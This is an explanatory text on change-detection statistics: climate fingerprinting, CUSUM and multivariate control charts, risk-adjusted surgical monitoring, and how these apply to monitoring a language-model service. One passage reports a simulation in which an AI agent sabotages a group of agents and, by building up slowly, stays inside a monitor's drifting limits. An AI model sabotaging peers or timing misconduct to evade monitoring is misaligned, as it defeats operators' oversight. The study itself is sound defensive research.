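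Baugh and McKinnon set a harder test, in which the control runs often came from a different climate model than the data. They used 266 simulated histories in place of observations and took the noise from each of 16 models in turn. When they estimated the noise patterns from control runs and chose the number of patterns by how well the regression fitted, the coverage of 90% intervals was nearly always below 90%. Coverage got worse with more control fields, because the procedure kept more meaningless patterns. The fixed patterns, with a better rule for choosing their number, gave coverage close to 90% for all 16 models, and most of the improvement came from the rule.

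In both papers, Li and Li found a human influence on real temperatures from 1951 to 2020 in all eight regions they studied, from eastern North America to the whole globe, with every method they compared. Results for the weaker influence of natural factors, such as volcanoes and the sun, varied. In the 2026 analysis, the intervals for natural factors in Eurasia lay entirely below zero, which would mean that temperatures responded in the opposite direction to the prediction. This may only reflect how hard it is to estimate a weak signal over a varied region, but it shows that a narrow interval can still be wrong.

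### The residual consistency test

More control runs do not help if the climate model itself simulates the wrong noise. Allen and Tett (1999), in *Checking for model consistency in optimal fingerprinting*, warned that models probably vary too little at small scales. Optimal weights would then favour those scales, with a risk of spurious detection. Their *residual consistency test* looks for this problem in four steps:

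1. Fit the expected pattern to the observations and subtract it. What remains, the residuals, should be noise.
2. Measure the strength of each retained noise pattern in the residuals, divide it by its simulated standard deviation, and square the result.
3. Add up the squares. With one fingerprint and *k* noise patterns, the total should average k − 1 and follow a chi-squared distribution. For ten patterns, the average is 9, and only 5% of totals should exceed 16.9.
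4. If the total is too large, the simulated noise is too weak. Keep fewer patterns and try again.

Passing this test is weak evidence that the simulated noise is right. If the real climate had twice the simulated variance in all ten patterns, the total would average 18, but the simulated noise would still pass about half the time. A detection test designed for 5% false alarms would then give about 17%.

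An error in one pattern can also offset an opposite error in another. And the residuals contain no information about the noise that matters most for detection, which is natural fluctuation that resembles the fingerprint. That fluctuation becomes part of the estimated amplitude, so step 1 subtracts it.

Climate models differ enough in their natural variability to affect how confidently it can be ruled out as a cause of warming. Sippel et al. (2021) note that in some models with high variability, the observed warming trend is only about twice the standard deviation of natural trends. If those models were right, it would be highly unlikely, but not entirely implausible, that natural variability caused a substantial part of the warming.

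Li and Li applied a new version of the test in 2026. Their noise model passed in North America and its three subregions but failed clearly for the globe, the Northern Hemisphere, its middle latitudes and Eurasia, perhaps because a single scaling factor cannot describe such large areas. In most regions, the simulated noise was stronger overall than the observed noise, which makes intervals too wide. The simulations could still have too little small-scale noise, as Allen and Tett feared.

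### McKitrick's criticism

McKitrick (2021), in *The IPCC’s attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed*, criticised the 1999 paper and called the method's results "unreliable and largely meaningless". The argument starts from the Gauss–Markov theorem, which proves that least squares is unbiased and has the smallest possible variance if the noise meets certain conditions. The noise must average zero whatever the expected pattern is and, after the weighting, must be uncorrelated and equally strong in every direction. McKitrick argues that Allen and Tett misstated these conditions and that their method does not satisfy them. He also says they never proved that the total in their residual test follows the chi-squared distribution, so passing the test would give no useful evidence about whether the regression is sound.

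A short calculation answers much of the objection about bias. For any weights f, the estimated amplitude is

f'y / f'g = a + (f' × noise) / f'g

If the weights come from control runs that are independent of the observations, and the noise averages zero, the last term also averages zero. A poor estimate of C therefore makes the amplitude estimate less precise but does not bias it.

The calculation assumes that g is correct, but researchers estimate g by averaging a limited number of forced runs, so some noise remains in it. With a single pattern, this noise tends to pull the estimated amplitude towards zero. *Total least squares*, a form of regression that allows for errors in both g and y, can correct the bias if the researcher knows the relative size of the two errors. Leaving out a cause is more dangerous, because the regression can add that cause's effect to the amplitude of a similar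 pattern.

The criticism is stronger on uncertainty, since the coverage experiments confirm that common versions of the method gave intervals that were too narrow. Li and colleagues dropped the word "optimal" from the name because the original optimality requires knowing C. The objection to the residual test is also partly right. The test can reveal a mismatch between simulated noise and residuals, but it can't show that the whole regression is sound.

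The methods with corrected intervals still detect human influence on temperature. Li, Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion for global warming in *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations Reaffirms Anthropogenic Effect*, using a different method, which corrects for the noise in g. The original detection didn't depend on optimal weights either, since the plain global mean also exceeded the threshold in 1997.

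### A derivation from physics

The fingerprint equation, y = a g + noise, began as a convenient assumption. Lucarini and Chekroun (2024), in *Detecting and Attributing Change in Climate and Complex Systems*, derived it from *response theory*, the branch of physics that predicts how a fluctuating system reacts to a small push. If u(s) is the strength of the push at time s, the average shift in a measurement at time t is approximately

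shift(t) = ∫ G(t − s) u(s) ds

where the integral covers all times up to t. The function G, called a Green's function, describes how strongly a brief push still affects the measurement after a given delay. Only past pushes count, so the equation describes cause and effect and not just correlation. Several small pushes simply add up, and the rest of the observed change is natural variability. The calculated shifts are the fingerprints, and with a perfect model that includes every cause, all their amplitudes should be 1.

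They tested the method on two climate models. The simpler one calculated temperature at 37 latitudes while carbon dioxide rose for 100 years and aerosols peaked after 50. Across 100 simulated histories, the method could attribute changes to both causes between years 30 and 50, but later lost the aerosol signal as it faded. In the second model, which had 2,048 grid points and rising carbon dioxide alone, attribution was robust after two decades. The estimated amplitudes centred on 1 in both models, but each model supplied both the fingerprints and the "observations", so the tests left out errors that affect real studies.

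The derivation requires small pushes and a stationary starting state, and the effects of past fluctuations must fade fairly quickly. Near a tipping point, the system recovers ever more slowly and can respond very strongly to a small push, so the fingerprints can be badly wrong. When two pushes interact, researchers can add further fingerprints for their joint effect. Differences between the model's natural variability and the real system's also distort the result. Lucarini and Chekroun therefore advise using many runs of one model instead of combining several models. This advice conflicts with the need for more control data, since Li and Li obtained their 181 control periods by pooling 29 simulations from many models.

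Lucarini and Chekroun say that the method extends to "virtually any complex system", including ecosystems and finance, but they tested it only on climate models. They present the derivation as an answer to recent criticism of the method. The derivation justifies the form of the equation but does not provide an accurate C, so it cannot correct intervals that are too narrow.

### Where an AI service may break the conditions

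A frequently updated AI service may not have a stationary starting state. Its users and their questions change, and each update can alter both a metric's average and its noise. A gradual change in users' questions might count as a small push, but replacing the model does not, because it replaces the system whose fluctuations define the baseline. If users take weeks to adapt to one update and another arrives in the meantime, the effects of the two overlap and may interact.

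Frequent updates also leave little data for estimating C. If updates are four weeks apart, there are only 28 daily readings between them. With ten metrics, estimation error alone would reduce the signal-to-noise ratio by about 17%, even if the days were independent. With 30 metrics, the estimate of C would have no inverse. Combining data from several versions of the service gives more readings, but each version may have different noise, which is also the drawback of combining climate models.

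Unlike climate scientists, operators can run the real system again without changing it, as Kaplan did by putting the same questions to each model twice. Repeated runs measure the randomness of the model and its servers but not the daily variation in what users ask. An operator who used only these runs to set alarm thresholds for live traffic would underestimate the noise and get too many false alarms.

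## Factories and hospitals: adding up evidence as it arrives

Hasselmann's method compares a block of data, such as 30 years of temperatures, with the baseline. A factory inspector has to decide much sooner, because a machine that has slipped out of adjustment produces scrap every hour. In 1924 Walter Shewhart, an engineer at the American manufacturer Western Electric, proposed plotting each measurement as it arrives and stopping the machine when one falls outside fixed limits, usually three standard deviations from the average. A Shewhart chart is simple, but it ignores everything before the latest measurement, so ten slightly high readings in a row raise no alarm. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a way to add up these small deviations, the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM.

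### The evidence in one observation

Page's chart needs a number for how strongly each observation points to a change, usually the *log-likelihood ratio*. This is the logarithm of the ratio of the observation's probability after the suspected change to its probability before. If a refusal rate of 11.2% is twice as probable after the change, its evidence is ln 2, or 0.69, and if it is half as probable, its evidence is −0.69. The probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their log-likelihood ratios add. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* bases all its methods on the fact that this ratio is, on average, negative before the change and positive afterwards.

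For normally distributed noise, the ratio is simple. Let y be the day's departure from the baseline average, in standard deviations, and suppose the change would raise the average by δ.

1. Before the change, the probability density of y is proportional to exp(−y²/2). Afterwards it is proportional to exp(−(y − δ)²/2).
2. The logarithm of the second divided by the first is (y² − (y − δ)²)/2, which equals δ(y − δ/2).
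3. The factor δ in front is the same every day and only rescales the threshold, so we can drop it. The evidence is then y − δ/2.

The amount subtracted, k = δ/2, is called the *allowance*. It is halfway between the old average and the new one, where an observation is equally probable under both. Each day's evidence averages −δ/2 before the change and +δ/2 after it.

The chart keeps a running total S, which starts at zero. Each day the operator computes

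S = max(0, S + evidence)

and raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Take the refusal rate with a baseline average of 10% and a standard deviation of one percentage point, and a chart designed to detect a rise of one point. Then δ = 1 and k = 0.5, and a threshold of 4.4 gives an average run length of about 500 days. The software changes on Thursday.

| Day | Refusal rate | Departure | Evidence | S |
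|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10.4% | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 9.1% | −0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 11.2% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Thursday | 10.9% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Friday | 11.6% | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Saturday | 10.3% | 0.3 | −0.2 | 2.0 |
| Sunday | 11.8% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Monday | 11.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| Tuesday | 11.5% | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.1 |

The alarm comes on the second Tuesday, although no single day was even two standard deviations above the baseline. This is a little sooner than average for such a chart, which typically needs about nine days of changed data.

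Without the reset at zero, 100 quiet days would take the total to about −50, and after a real change it would need about another 100 days to climb back to zero. Page arrived at the reset by repeating a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough either way. The test restarts from zero each time it ends in "no change", and raises the alarm the first time it ends in "change". Some software for detecting drift uses the closely related Page–Hinkley test.

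### Comparison with simpler charts

A common alternative is the *exponentially weighted average*, which gives the newest observation a fixed share of the weight, such as 10%, and the previous average the rest, so the influence of old observations fades gradually. The table compares the three charts, each set to detect shifts in both directions with an average run length of 500 days. It gives the mean number of days of changed data before each chart raises an alarm.

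| Shift (standard deviations) | Each day alone | Weighted average, 10% on the newest day | CUSUM with k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 374 | 106 | 145 |
| 0.5 | 201 | 31 | 39 |
| 1 | 55 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

Adding up evidence helps most when the shift is small. For a shift of three standard deviations, one day's data is often enough to detect it, and the chart that uses each day's data alone is the fastest of the three. Xie and colleagues note that this chart is optimal for an operator who wants the best chance of an alarm at the moment of the change.

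The CUSUM and the weighted average perform similarly, and neither is better in every case. A CUSUM with k = 0.5 is designed for a shift of 1. When the true shift is only 0.25, its total still tends to fall, so any alarm comes mainly by chance. The weakness of the weighted average is *inertia*. If it is well below the baseline when the metric rises, it must first climb back, whereas a CUSUM can never fall below zero.

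A chart with an average run length of 500 days can still give a false alarm much sooner. With independent data, the time to a false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so this chart has an 18% chance of one within the first 100 days.

### What the optimality proofs cover

Among charts whose average run length is at least some chosen value, the CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay. A chart's worst-case delay is its longest average delay across every date on which the change could happen and every possible history of observations before that date. Gary Lorden proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that the CUSUM's worst-case delay approaches the lowest possible value as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides proved in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (1986) that it equals the lowest possible value at any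 false-alarm rate.

When false alarms are rare, the best possible delay is approximately

delay ≈ ln(average run length) / D

where D is the average evidence per observation after the change, before dropping any constant factor. For a normal shift of δ standard deviations, D = δ²/2. Halving the shift therefore quadruples the delay, as the square-root rule would suggest. Rarer false alarms cost much less. Making them ten times rarer adds ln 10 / D, which is 4.6 days for a shift of one standard deviation. The formula is only a guide to the total, since it gives 12 days for the chart in the worked example, where the true average is about nine.

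Both proofs assume that the operator knows the exact distribution of the data before and after the change, and that the observations are independent. Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, call the worst-case criterion overly pessimistic because it supposes that the data just before the change were as unhelpful as possible. They prefer to average over the possible data before the change and take the worst case only over the date of the change, but at the time nobody had found the exact optimum under that criterion.

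The *Shiryaev–Roberts procedure* has the shortest average delay of any chart for a monitor that runs for years and restarts after each false alarm. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates of the suspected change, whereas the CUSUM uses only the date with the largest ratio. The two have similar delays when false alarms are rare, so the choice between them matters less than whether the assumptions hold.

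Autocorrelation is the most damaging failure because the chart counts each day in a run of high days as fresh evidence, even though the run partly repeats the same chance event. By a rough calculation, a correlation of 0.3 between each day's noise and the previous day's cuts the average run length of the chart in the worked example from 500 days to well below 100. The usual remedy is to fit a model that predicts each day from the days before and chart its prediction errors. Errors in the assumed distributions are harder to repair, but some newer monitors, based on betting against the hypothesis of no change, can work without knowledge of the distribution after the change.

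### Several metrics and a known direction

A factory usually measures several properties of each part, and an AI service has several metrics. In 1987 the statistician J. D. Healy worked out the CUSUM for this case. Let y now be the list of the day's departures from baseline, g the shift that the change would cause in each metric, and C the noise covariance. If the noise is normal and C stays the same after the change, the log-likelihood ratio is

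evidence = g'C⁻¹y − ½ g'C⁻¹g

The first term is the optimal fingerprint applied to the day's data, with the same weights f = C⁻¹g that Hasselmann derived by maximising the signal-to-noise ratio. The second is the allowance. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) describes the chart in a rescaled form. Let λ = √(g'C⁻¹g), the signal-to-noise ratio of one day's data. Dividing the evidence by λ gives a combination with a standard deviation of 1 at baseline, a shift of λ after the change, and an allowance of λ/2.

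This reduces the problem of monitoring many metrics to that of monitoring one, so an operator can use the ordinary thresholds and delay formulas. Moustakides's proof also applies, because the evidence is the exact log-likelihood ratio for all the metrics together. If g and C are right and the days are independent, no other chart with the same average run length has a shorter worst-case delay, however it combines the metrics. The delay is roughly 2 ln(average run length) / g'C⁻¹g. The denominator is the quantity climate scientists use to measure how detectable a pattern is, and the larger it is, the sooner a monitor will detect the pattern.

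The direction of g matters more than its size. Doubling every entry of g doubles the allowance but leaves the relative weights unchanged. An operator who knows which metrics a fault would move, and in what proportion, can therefore use the right combination without knowing how severe the fault will be.

### Hotelling's broad test

Harold Hotelling, an American statistician, had introduced a chart for several correlated measurements in 1947, using data on bombsights. His statistic is

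T² = y'C⁻¹y

which measures how far the day's data lie from the baseline after allowing for the size and correlation of the noise. It is a broad test. Its delay depends on the size of the shift relative to the noise, and a shift in any direction with the same λ is equally easy to detect. When C is known exactly, T² at baseline follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are metrics. When the operator has to estimate C, the threshold must be higher.

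This example shows how much knowing the direction helps, using ten metrics, a shift with λ = 1 and charts with an average run length of 500 days. The unexpected shift in the last column is just as large, but its pattern h has no overlap with g once we account for the noise (g'C⁻¹h = 0).

| Chart | Days to detect the expected shift | Days to detect the unexpected shift |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the optimal fingerprint | 9 | 500 (false alarms only) |
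| Optimal fingerprint, each day alone | 33 | 500 (false alarms only) |
| T², each day alone | 209 | 209 |

Testing for the right pattern cuts the detection delay from 209 days to 33, and adding up the evidence cuts it to 9. A shift exactly opposite to the expected one would keep the CUSUM at zero. With two metrics instead of ten, T² would detect a shift of this size in about 85 days.

A broad test can also accumulate evidence, but the order of the steps matters. Bersimis and colleagues report that charts perform poorly when they compute T², or its square root, for each day and then add up the results. It is better to add up each metric's daily departures first, then measure the overall size of those totals. Chance departures in opposite directions cancel when added, but daily values of T² or its square root can't cancel because they are never negative.

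Douglas Hawkins proposed a compromise for the common case in which a fault shifts a single unknown metric. His method tracks the part of each metric that the other metrics don't predict, called the residual. For example, if answers are longer than usual on a day when users' questions are also longer, only the unexplained part of the increase counts. Each residual is the optimal combination of metrics for detecting a shift in that metric alone. Running a CUSUM on each residual therefore amounts to running a small set of Healy's charts, which must share a limit on false alarms.

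*Directionally Sensitive Multivariate Statistical Process Control Procedures with Application to Syndromic Surveillance* (Fricker, 2007) compares methods for spotting disease outbreaks in routine health data. A multivariate CUSUM that detects only increases performed best in simulations, but on real data it did about as well as a separate CUSUM for each series.

### Ramps and cycles

A CUSUM assumes that the metric jumps to a new level and stays there. In 1992 George Box and José Ramírez described *cumulative score charts* for changes with other shapes. The operator writes down the expected shape over time, r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, multiplies each day's departure by that day's value, and adds up the products:

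Q = r₁y₁ + r₂y₂ + r₃y₃ + …

For a sudden jump, every r is 1 and Q is an ordinary cumulative sum. For a *ramp*, such as a tool wearing down, r takes the values 1, 2, 3 and so on, and for a cycle it follows a sine wave. This is the optimal fingerprint applied to days instead of metrics, for noise that is independent from day to day. If the size of the change is also known, the chart can subtract half the shift expected on each day and reset at zero, as Page's chart does.

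How much the score gains over a plain sum of the departures depends on the shape of the shift. If a metric rises by 0.05 standard deviations a day for 28 days, the score for a ramp has a signal-to-noise ratio of 4.4 and the plain sum has a ratio of 3.8, so the plain sum loses little. If the metric instead develops a weekly cycle that swings half a standard deviation either way, the ups and downs cancel over four weeks. The plain sum then has a ratio of zero, while the score for the cycle has a ratio of 1.9.

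These figures assume that the chart's pattern starts at the right time. If a score's cycle is a quarter of a period out of step, its ratio is also zero. An operator who does not know the timing can track a sine and a cosine score together. For a ramp, the operator can compare several starting dates, but this causes more false alarms.

### Adjusting for risk in surgery

Surgeons' patients vary much more than the raw material for factory parts. If a surgeon begins to accept older and sicker patients, more of them will die even if the surgeon's skill is unchanged, and an ordinary CUSUM will raise an alarm. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, solved this by giving each patient a separate baseline. They used records of 6,994 heart operations at a British centre between 1992 and 1998. They estimated each patient's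 risk of dying within 30 days from the Parsonnet score, which combines risk factors such as age, diabetes and earlier heart surgery. They fitted the relation between score and risk to the centre's own early data.

Their chart tests whether the odds of death have doubled. For a patient whose predicted risk is p, the log-likelihood ratio gives

- evidence if the patient dies: ln(2 / (1 + p))
- evidence if the patient survives: −ln(1 + p)

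| Predicted risk | Patient dies | Patient survives |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | +0.67 | −0.02 |
| 50% | +0.29 | −0.41 |

The death of a low-risk patient counts more than twice as much against the surgeon as the death of a high-risk patient. Saving a high-risk patient counts about 20 times as much in the surgeon's favour as saving a low-risk one. The total then changes little when the mix of patients changes, provided the predicted risks are right.

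The same adjustment would suit a language model whose users begin to ask more dangerous questions. An operator could predict the chance of a refusal from the content of each request and chart the refusals that the prediction doesn't explain. The prediction becomes part of the baseline, so errors in it can look like a change in the model. In surgery, results improved during the 1990s, so the original Parsonnet formula came to predict too many deaths. A surgeon measured against it could have become worse than colleagues and still appeared better than expected.

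### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals raised the question of whether such charts could have saved lives. A public inquiry estimated that 30 to 35 more children under the age of one died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary between 1991 and 1995 than would have at a typical unit. Harold Shipman, a family doctor near Manchester, murdered patients for more than two decades until his arrest in 1998, and a second inquiry identified 215 victims.

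In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a method closely related to the CUSUM to the Bristol and Shipman records. For Bristol, they compared deaths among children under one between 1984 and 1995 with national results. For Shipman, they compared deaths among patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997 with the number expected for people of the same age and sex. They also monitored a team of adult heart surgeons in London, adjusting for each patient's risk.

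With reasonable thresholds, the Bristol chart could have raised an alarm after the 1991 national register of heart operations was published. The Shipman chart could have done so in 1985 or in 1997, depending on the data source and comparison group. None of the London surgeons departed significantly from expected performance.

The 12-year gap for Shipman came from the choice of data and baseline, and a better rule for adding up evidence would not have closed it. The Bristol result shows another limit, because a chart that compares a hospital with the country can't raise an alarm until the national figures appear. Both analyses also benefited from hindsight, since the researchers already knew which hospital or doctor to examine and which way the death rate had moved.

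The sequential probability ratio test they used, unlike a CUSUM, does not reset at zero. A long period of good results can therefore push the running total well below zero, and a later run of bad results must make up that difference before it raises an alarm. This matters little for someone whose performance was always poor, but it can hide a decline in someone who was once very good.

### The cost of watching many units

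Without hindsight, a health service would have to monitor every doctor. Suppose it watches 10,000 of them, each with a chart that gives a false alarm once every 100 years on average. The service will investigate about 100 innocent doctors a year. To reduce this to one a year, it must make each chart's false alarms 100 times rarer by raising the threshold by about ln 100, or 4.6 units of evidence.

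That extra evidence comes from patients' deaths. If a doctor's patients die at twice the expected rate, the evidence grows on average by 2 ln 2 − 1 = 0.39 units for each death expected at the normal rate. Collecting 4.6 more units takes as long as it would normally take for 12 patients to die, and in that time 24 die. The stricter threshold therefore leads to about 12 more excess deaths before the alarm for each doctor who is dangerous.

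Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the charts fully account for the differences between innocent doctors. A doctor with many patients in nursing homes will see more deaths every year than age and sex predict, and the accumulated excess will eventually cross any threshold. One remedy is to treat some variation between doctors as part of the baseline noise, which prevents many false alarms but makes a moderately dangerous doctor harder to find.

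An AI company that tracks 50 metrics in each of 20 languages faces the same difficulty with its 1,000 charts. If each has an average run length of 500 days, engineers will receive about two false alarms a day.

### Baselines that follow the system

All these charts compare new data with a baseline that the operator has set or predicted in advance, which is awkward if the system is supposed to change. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) studied a simulated group of five AI agents that answered 50 questions and learned from one another. The correct answers to ten questions changed over time. The researchers summarised the group's answers at each step in a single number and charted it with limits based on the average and standard deviation of earlier values.

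When they fixed the limits after an initial period, the chart raised repeated false alarms as the agents learned. When they recalculated the limits from the latest 200 steps, the number mostly stayed within them. They then made one agent a saboteur that, from step 400, answered other agents with a meaningless phrase, eventually 75% of the time. When the sabotage built up over 10 steps, the chart with recalculated limits detected it clearly. When it built up over 800 steps, the limits drifted with it and the number mostly stayed inside them, while the other agents' accuracy slowly fell.

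Suppose the system shifts once and stays there. After 200 steps, every value in the window comes from the shifted system, so the chart cannot distinguish it from a system that was always like that, and the chance of an alarm returns to the false-alarm rate. Helm and colleagues point out that a CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness. It can keep the evidence it collected while the shift was entering the window, but that evidence never builds up if the change is slow enough.

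They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every adversary. They have proved only part of this, for moving baselines. The proof assumes, among other things, that observations are independent, and their simulation violates that assumption. They also computed the summary number from the whole run, including later steps, so a live monitor would need a modified version.

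The surgical charts suggest a partial way around the conflict. Steiner and colleagues also let the baseline move, but only to account for the patient's measured risk. A monitor for learning agents could likewise adjust its baseline for recorded changes in the correct answers and keep everything else fixed. Slow sabotage would then still show up, unless it also corrupted the records used for the adjustment.

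## A worked example with two metrics of a language model

The surgical charts adjust for each patient's recorded risk. An operator without such records can sometimes use a second metric instead, if it responds to the same disturbances as the first. The following example uses invented numbers to show how this works and how it can fail.

Suppose an operator tracks two daily metrics of a language model. Coding success is the share of programming tasks the model completes, and chat success is the share of ordinary conversations in which it answers the user's question. Each metric is scaled so that its daily noise has a standard deviation of 1. The mix of traffic accounts for four fifths of the variance in each, because both fall on days when users ask harder things. The remaining fifth is independent between the two, so their correlation is 0.8.

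A faulty update then shifts coding success by 0.5 and leaves chat success unchanged. A real fault would lower coding success, but reversing every sign doesn't affect the arithmetic, so we can treat the shift as positive.

### Calculating the weights

The expected pattern is g = (0.5, 0), and C has 1s on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. To invert a two-by-two table of this kind, change the sign of the off-diagonal entries and divide everything by 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. The optimal fingerprint is then

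f = C⁻¹g = (0.5 / 0.36, −0.4 / 0.36) = (1.39, −1.11)

Only the proportions matter, so the weights are (1, −0.8) and the monitor tracks coding success minus 0.8 times chat success.

Chat success gets a large weight, although the fault doesn't affect it, because it shows how much of the day's change in coding success is due to traffic. If both metrics are 1 above baseline, traffic is the likely reason, and the combination is only 0.2. If coding success is 1 above baseline and chat success is at baseline, the combination is 1.

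The variance of the combination is 1 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36, so its standard deviation is 0.6. The subtraction reduces the standard deviation of the noise by 40% and leaves the shift unchanged.

| Monitor | Shift | Standard deviation | Daily signal-to-noise ratio | Days for a single test | CUSUM delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding success alone | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 25 | 24 |
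| Plain average of the two | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 89 | 54 |
| Optimal fingerprint | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 9 | 11 |

The single test averages all the days since the update. It checks for a shift in one direction only, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fault, so it needs a total signal-to-noise ratio of 2.49. By the square-root rule, this takes (2.49 / daily ratio)² days.

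The last column is for an operator who checks every day and accepts one false alarm a year on average. Each CUSUM has an allowance of half the shift it is designed to detect. The delays come from an approximation that David Siegmund published in 1985, which *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses because it is simple:

average time to an alarm ≈ (exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

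Here Δ is the actual shift minus the allowance, in standard deviations of the monitor, and b is the alarm threshold plus 1.166. For the optimal fingerprint the allowance is 0.42. With a threshold of 4.7, the average time to an alarm is 365 days when nothing has changed (Δ = −0.42) and 11 days after the fault (Δ = +0.42).

The plain average does worst because it dilutes the shift by half and keeps nearly all the traffic noise.

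### When the fault has a different pattern

Now suppose the fault shifts both metrics by 0.5. The weights (1, −0.8) subtract most of the shift along with the noise, leaving 0.1, so the single test needs 223 days. The CUSUM takes about 119 days. The plain average is the optimal fingerprint for this fault, and it needs 22 days.

The next table gives the number of days needed to detect each of three possible faults with each monitor, using a single test with the same error rates as before. It also includes a broad test, Hotelling's T² on the averages of the two metrics.

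| Fault | Coding alone | Plain average | Weights (1, −0.8) | Broad test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding shifts by 0.5 | 25 | 89 | 9 | 14 |
| Both shift by 0.5 | 25 | 22 | 223 | 35 |
| Chat shifts by 0.5 | Never | 89 | Never | 14 |

With only two metrics, the broad test takes only five days longer than the optimal fingerprint to detect the expected fault, and it can also detect the other two. An operator who expects either a coding fault or a general one could instead run the fingerprint and the plain average together, each with a 2.5% false-alarm rate. This pair would take about 11 days to detect the coding fault and 28 to detect the general one, but 113 to detect a fault in chat alone.

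A metric can also move in the opposite direction from what the operator expects. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes models whose accuracy collapsed within the first 20 turns of a dialogue. Scores for the coherence and stability of their answers did not fall, because the failing models' replies became more alike and still read smoothly. A monitor set to flag only a drop in those scores would have missed the failure. A monitor set to flag changes in either direction would have raised an alarm, but the direction of the change would not have shown whether the answers were right.

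### When the noise is different

If the true correlation is 0.5 instead of 0.8, chat success predicts the traffic noise in coding success less well. The standard deviation of the combination is then 0.92, but the operator still sets the threshold as if it were 0.6. The single test's false-alarm rate rises from 5% to about 14%, and the CUSUM gives a false alarm about every 46 days instead of once a year.

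The wrong weights do much less harm than the wrong threshold. With a corrected threshold, detection takes 21 days with the old weights, compared with 19 with the best weights and 25 with coding success alone. The old weights remain better than coding success alone as long as the true correlation is above 0.4.

An error of this size could easily arise by chance. If 28 independent daily readings show a correlation of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.61 to 0.90, and at 0.61 the false-alarm rate would be 11%. The operator can reduce the risk by using one set of days to choose the weights and another to measure the combination's standard deviation, as climate scientists do with separate control runs.

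Autocorrelation affects the number of days as well. If the correlation between one day's noise and the next is ρ, then *n* days contain roughly as much information as

n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent days. With ρ = 0.5 this is a third, so the fingerprint needs about 27 days instead of 9. (The formula slightly overstates the loss in short records, and a more exact calculation gives 25.) An operator who ignores the autocorrelation and tests after nine days has a false-alarm rate of about 15%.

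Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, used this formula on 66 metrics from 202 conversations between people and language models. The average correlation between one turn and the next ranged from 0.06 to 0.93, depending on the type of metric. Of 81 associations that were statistically significant under the usual test, 34 were no longer significant after correcting for this dependence. The data came from five users and describe turns within a conversation, so an operator can't use them to estimate how similar one day's metrics are to the next day's.

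The way a metric is built can create autocorrelation. Averages over neighbouring 20-turn rolling windows had a correlation of 0.91, because the windows share 19 turns. Similarly, neighbouring values of a seven-day moving average have a correlation of 0.86 even if the daily readings are independent. A CUSUM should therefore use the daily readings rather than the moving average.

Detection time also depends on which part of the noise persists. Suppose each metric has an autocorrelation of 0.5, but only because the traffic mix changes slowly. Subtracting 0.8 times chat success from coding success removes most of the traffic noise, so the combination has an autocorrelation of only 0.06. Detecting the shift then takes about 11 days with the fingerprint and nearly 90 with coding success alone. An operator should therefore measure the autocorrelation of the combination itself.

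### When the baseline is short

All these figures assume that the operator knows the average of each metric before the update exactly. In practice the operator has to estimate it, and this adds noise that more data after the update can't remove. With a baseline of 28 days, the numbers of days for the original fault become:

- optimal fingerprint: 13 instead of 9
- coding success alone: 212 instead of 25
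- plain average: never, however long the operator waits

A short baseline therefore makes good weights more valuable. Comparing one week with the next is even less sensitive. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a daily monitoring system that compares two separate seven-day averages, and gives a formula for the smallest shift this comparison can reliably detect. If the days are independent, the smallest detectable shift is about 1.5 daily standard deviations for a two-sided test, which is three times the shift in coding success in this example.

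### Obtaining the expected pattern

An operator can measure g by *fault injection*, which means introducing a known fault into a copy of the system and recording how each metric changes. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) describes a fault-injection tool that alters chosen bits in a graphics processor while a language model runs, then measures the model's accuracy and the quality of its text.

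*Quality Metrics for LLM-Generated Asset Administration Shells* (2026) used more ordinary faults. The researchers had language models write standardised descriptions of industrial equipment, and degraded the process by making the output more random, using smaller models or damaging the instructions. They measured how consistently each quality metric followed the severity of the damage. This helps in choosing metrics, but g also requires the size of each metric's response. The models often inferred the task even from badly damaged instructions, so an injected fault may need to be severe before it produces a measurable pattern.

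An operator can also measure g for a bug that developers have since fixed, by sending the same requests to the versions before and after the fix and taking the difference in the metrics. *Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collected 90 silent errors, which lower the quality of answers without producing an error message, from vLLM and SGLang, two widely used open-source programs for running language models. One error cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, by nearly 30%, and developers spent months pursuing wrong explanations. The causes of the 90 errors were spread across the software, from scheduling code to rounding errors, so a single pattern is unlikely to cover them all.

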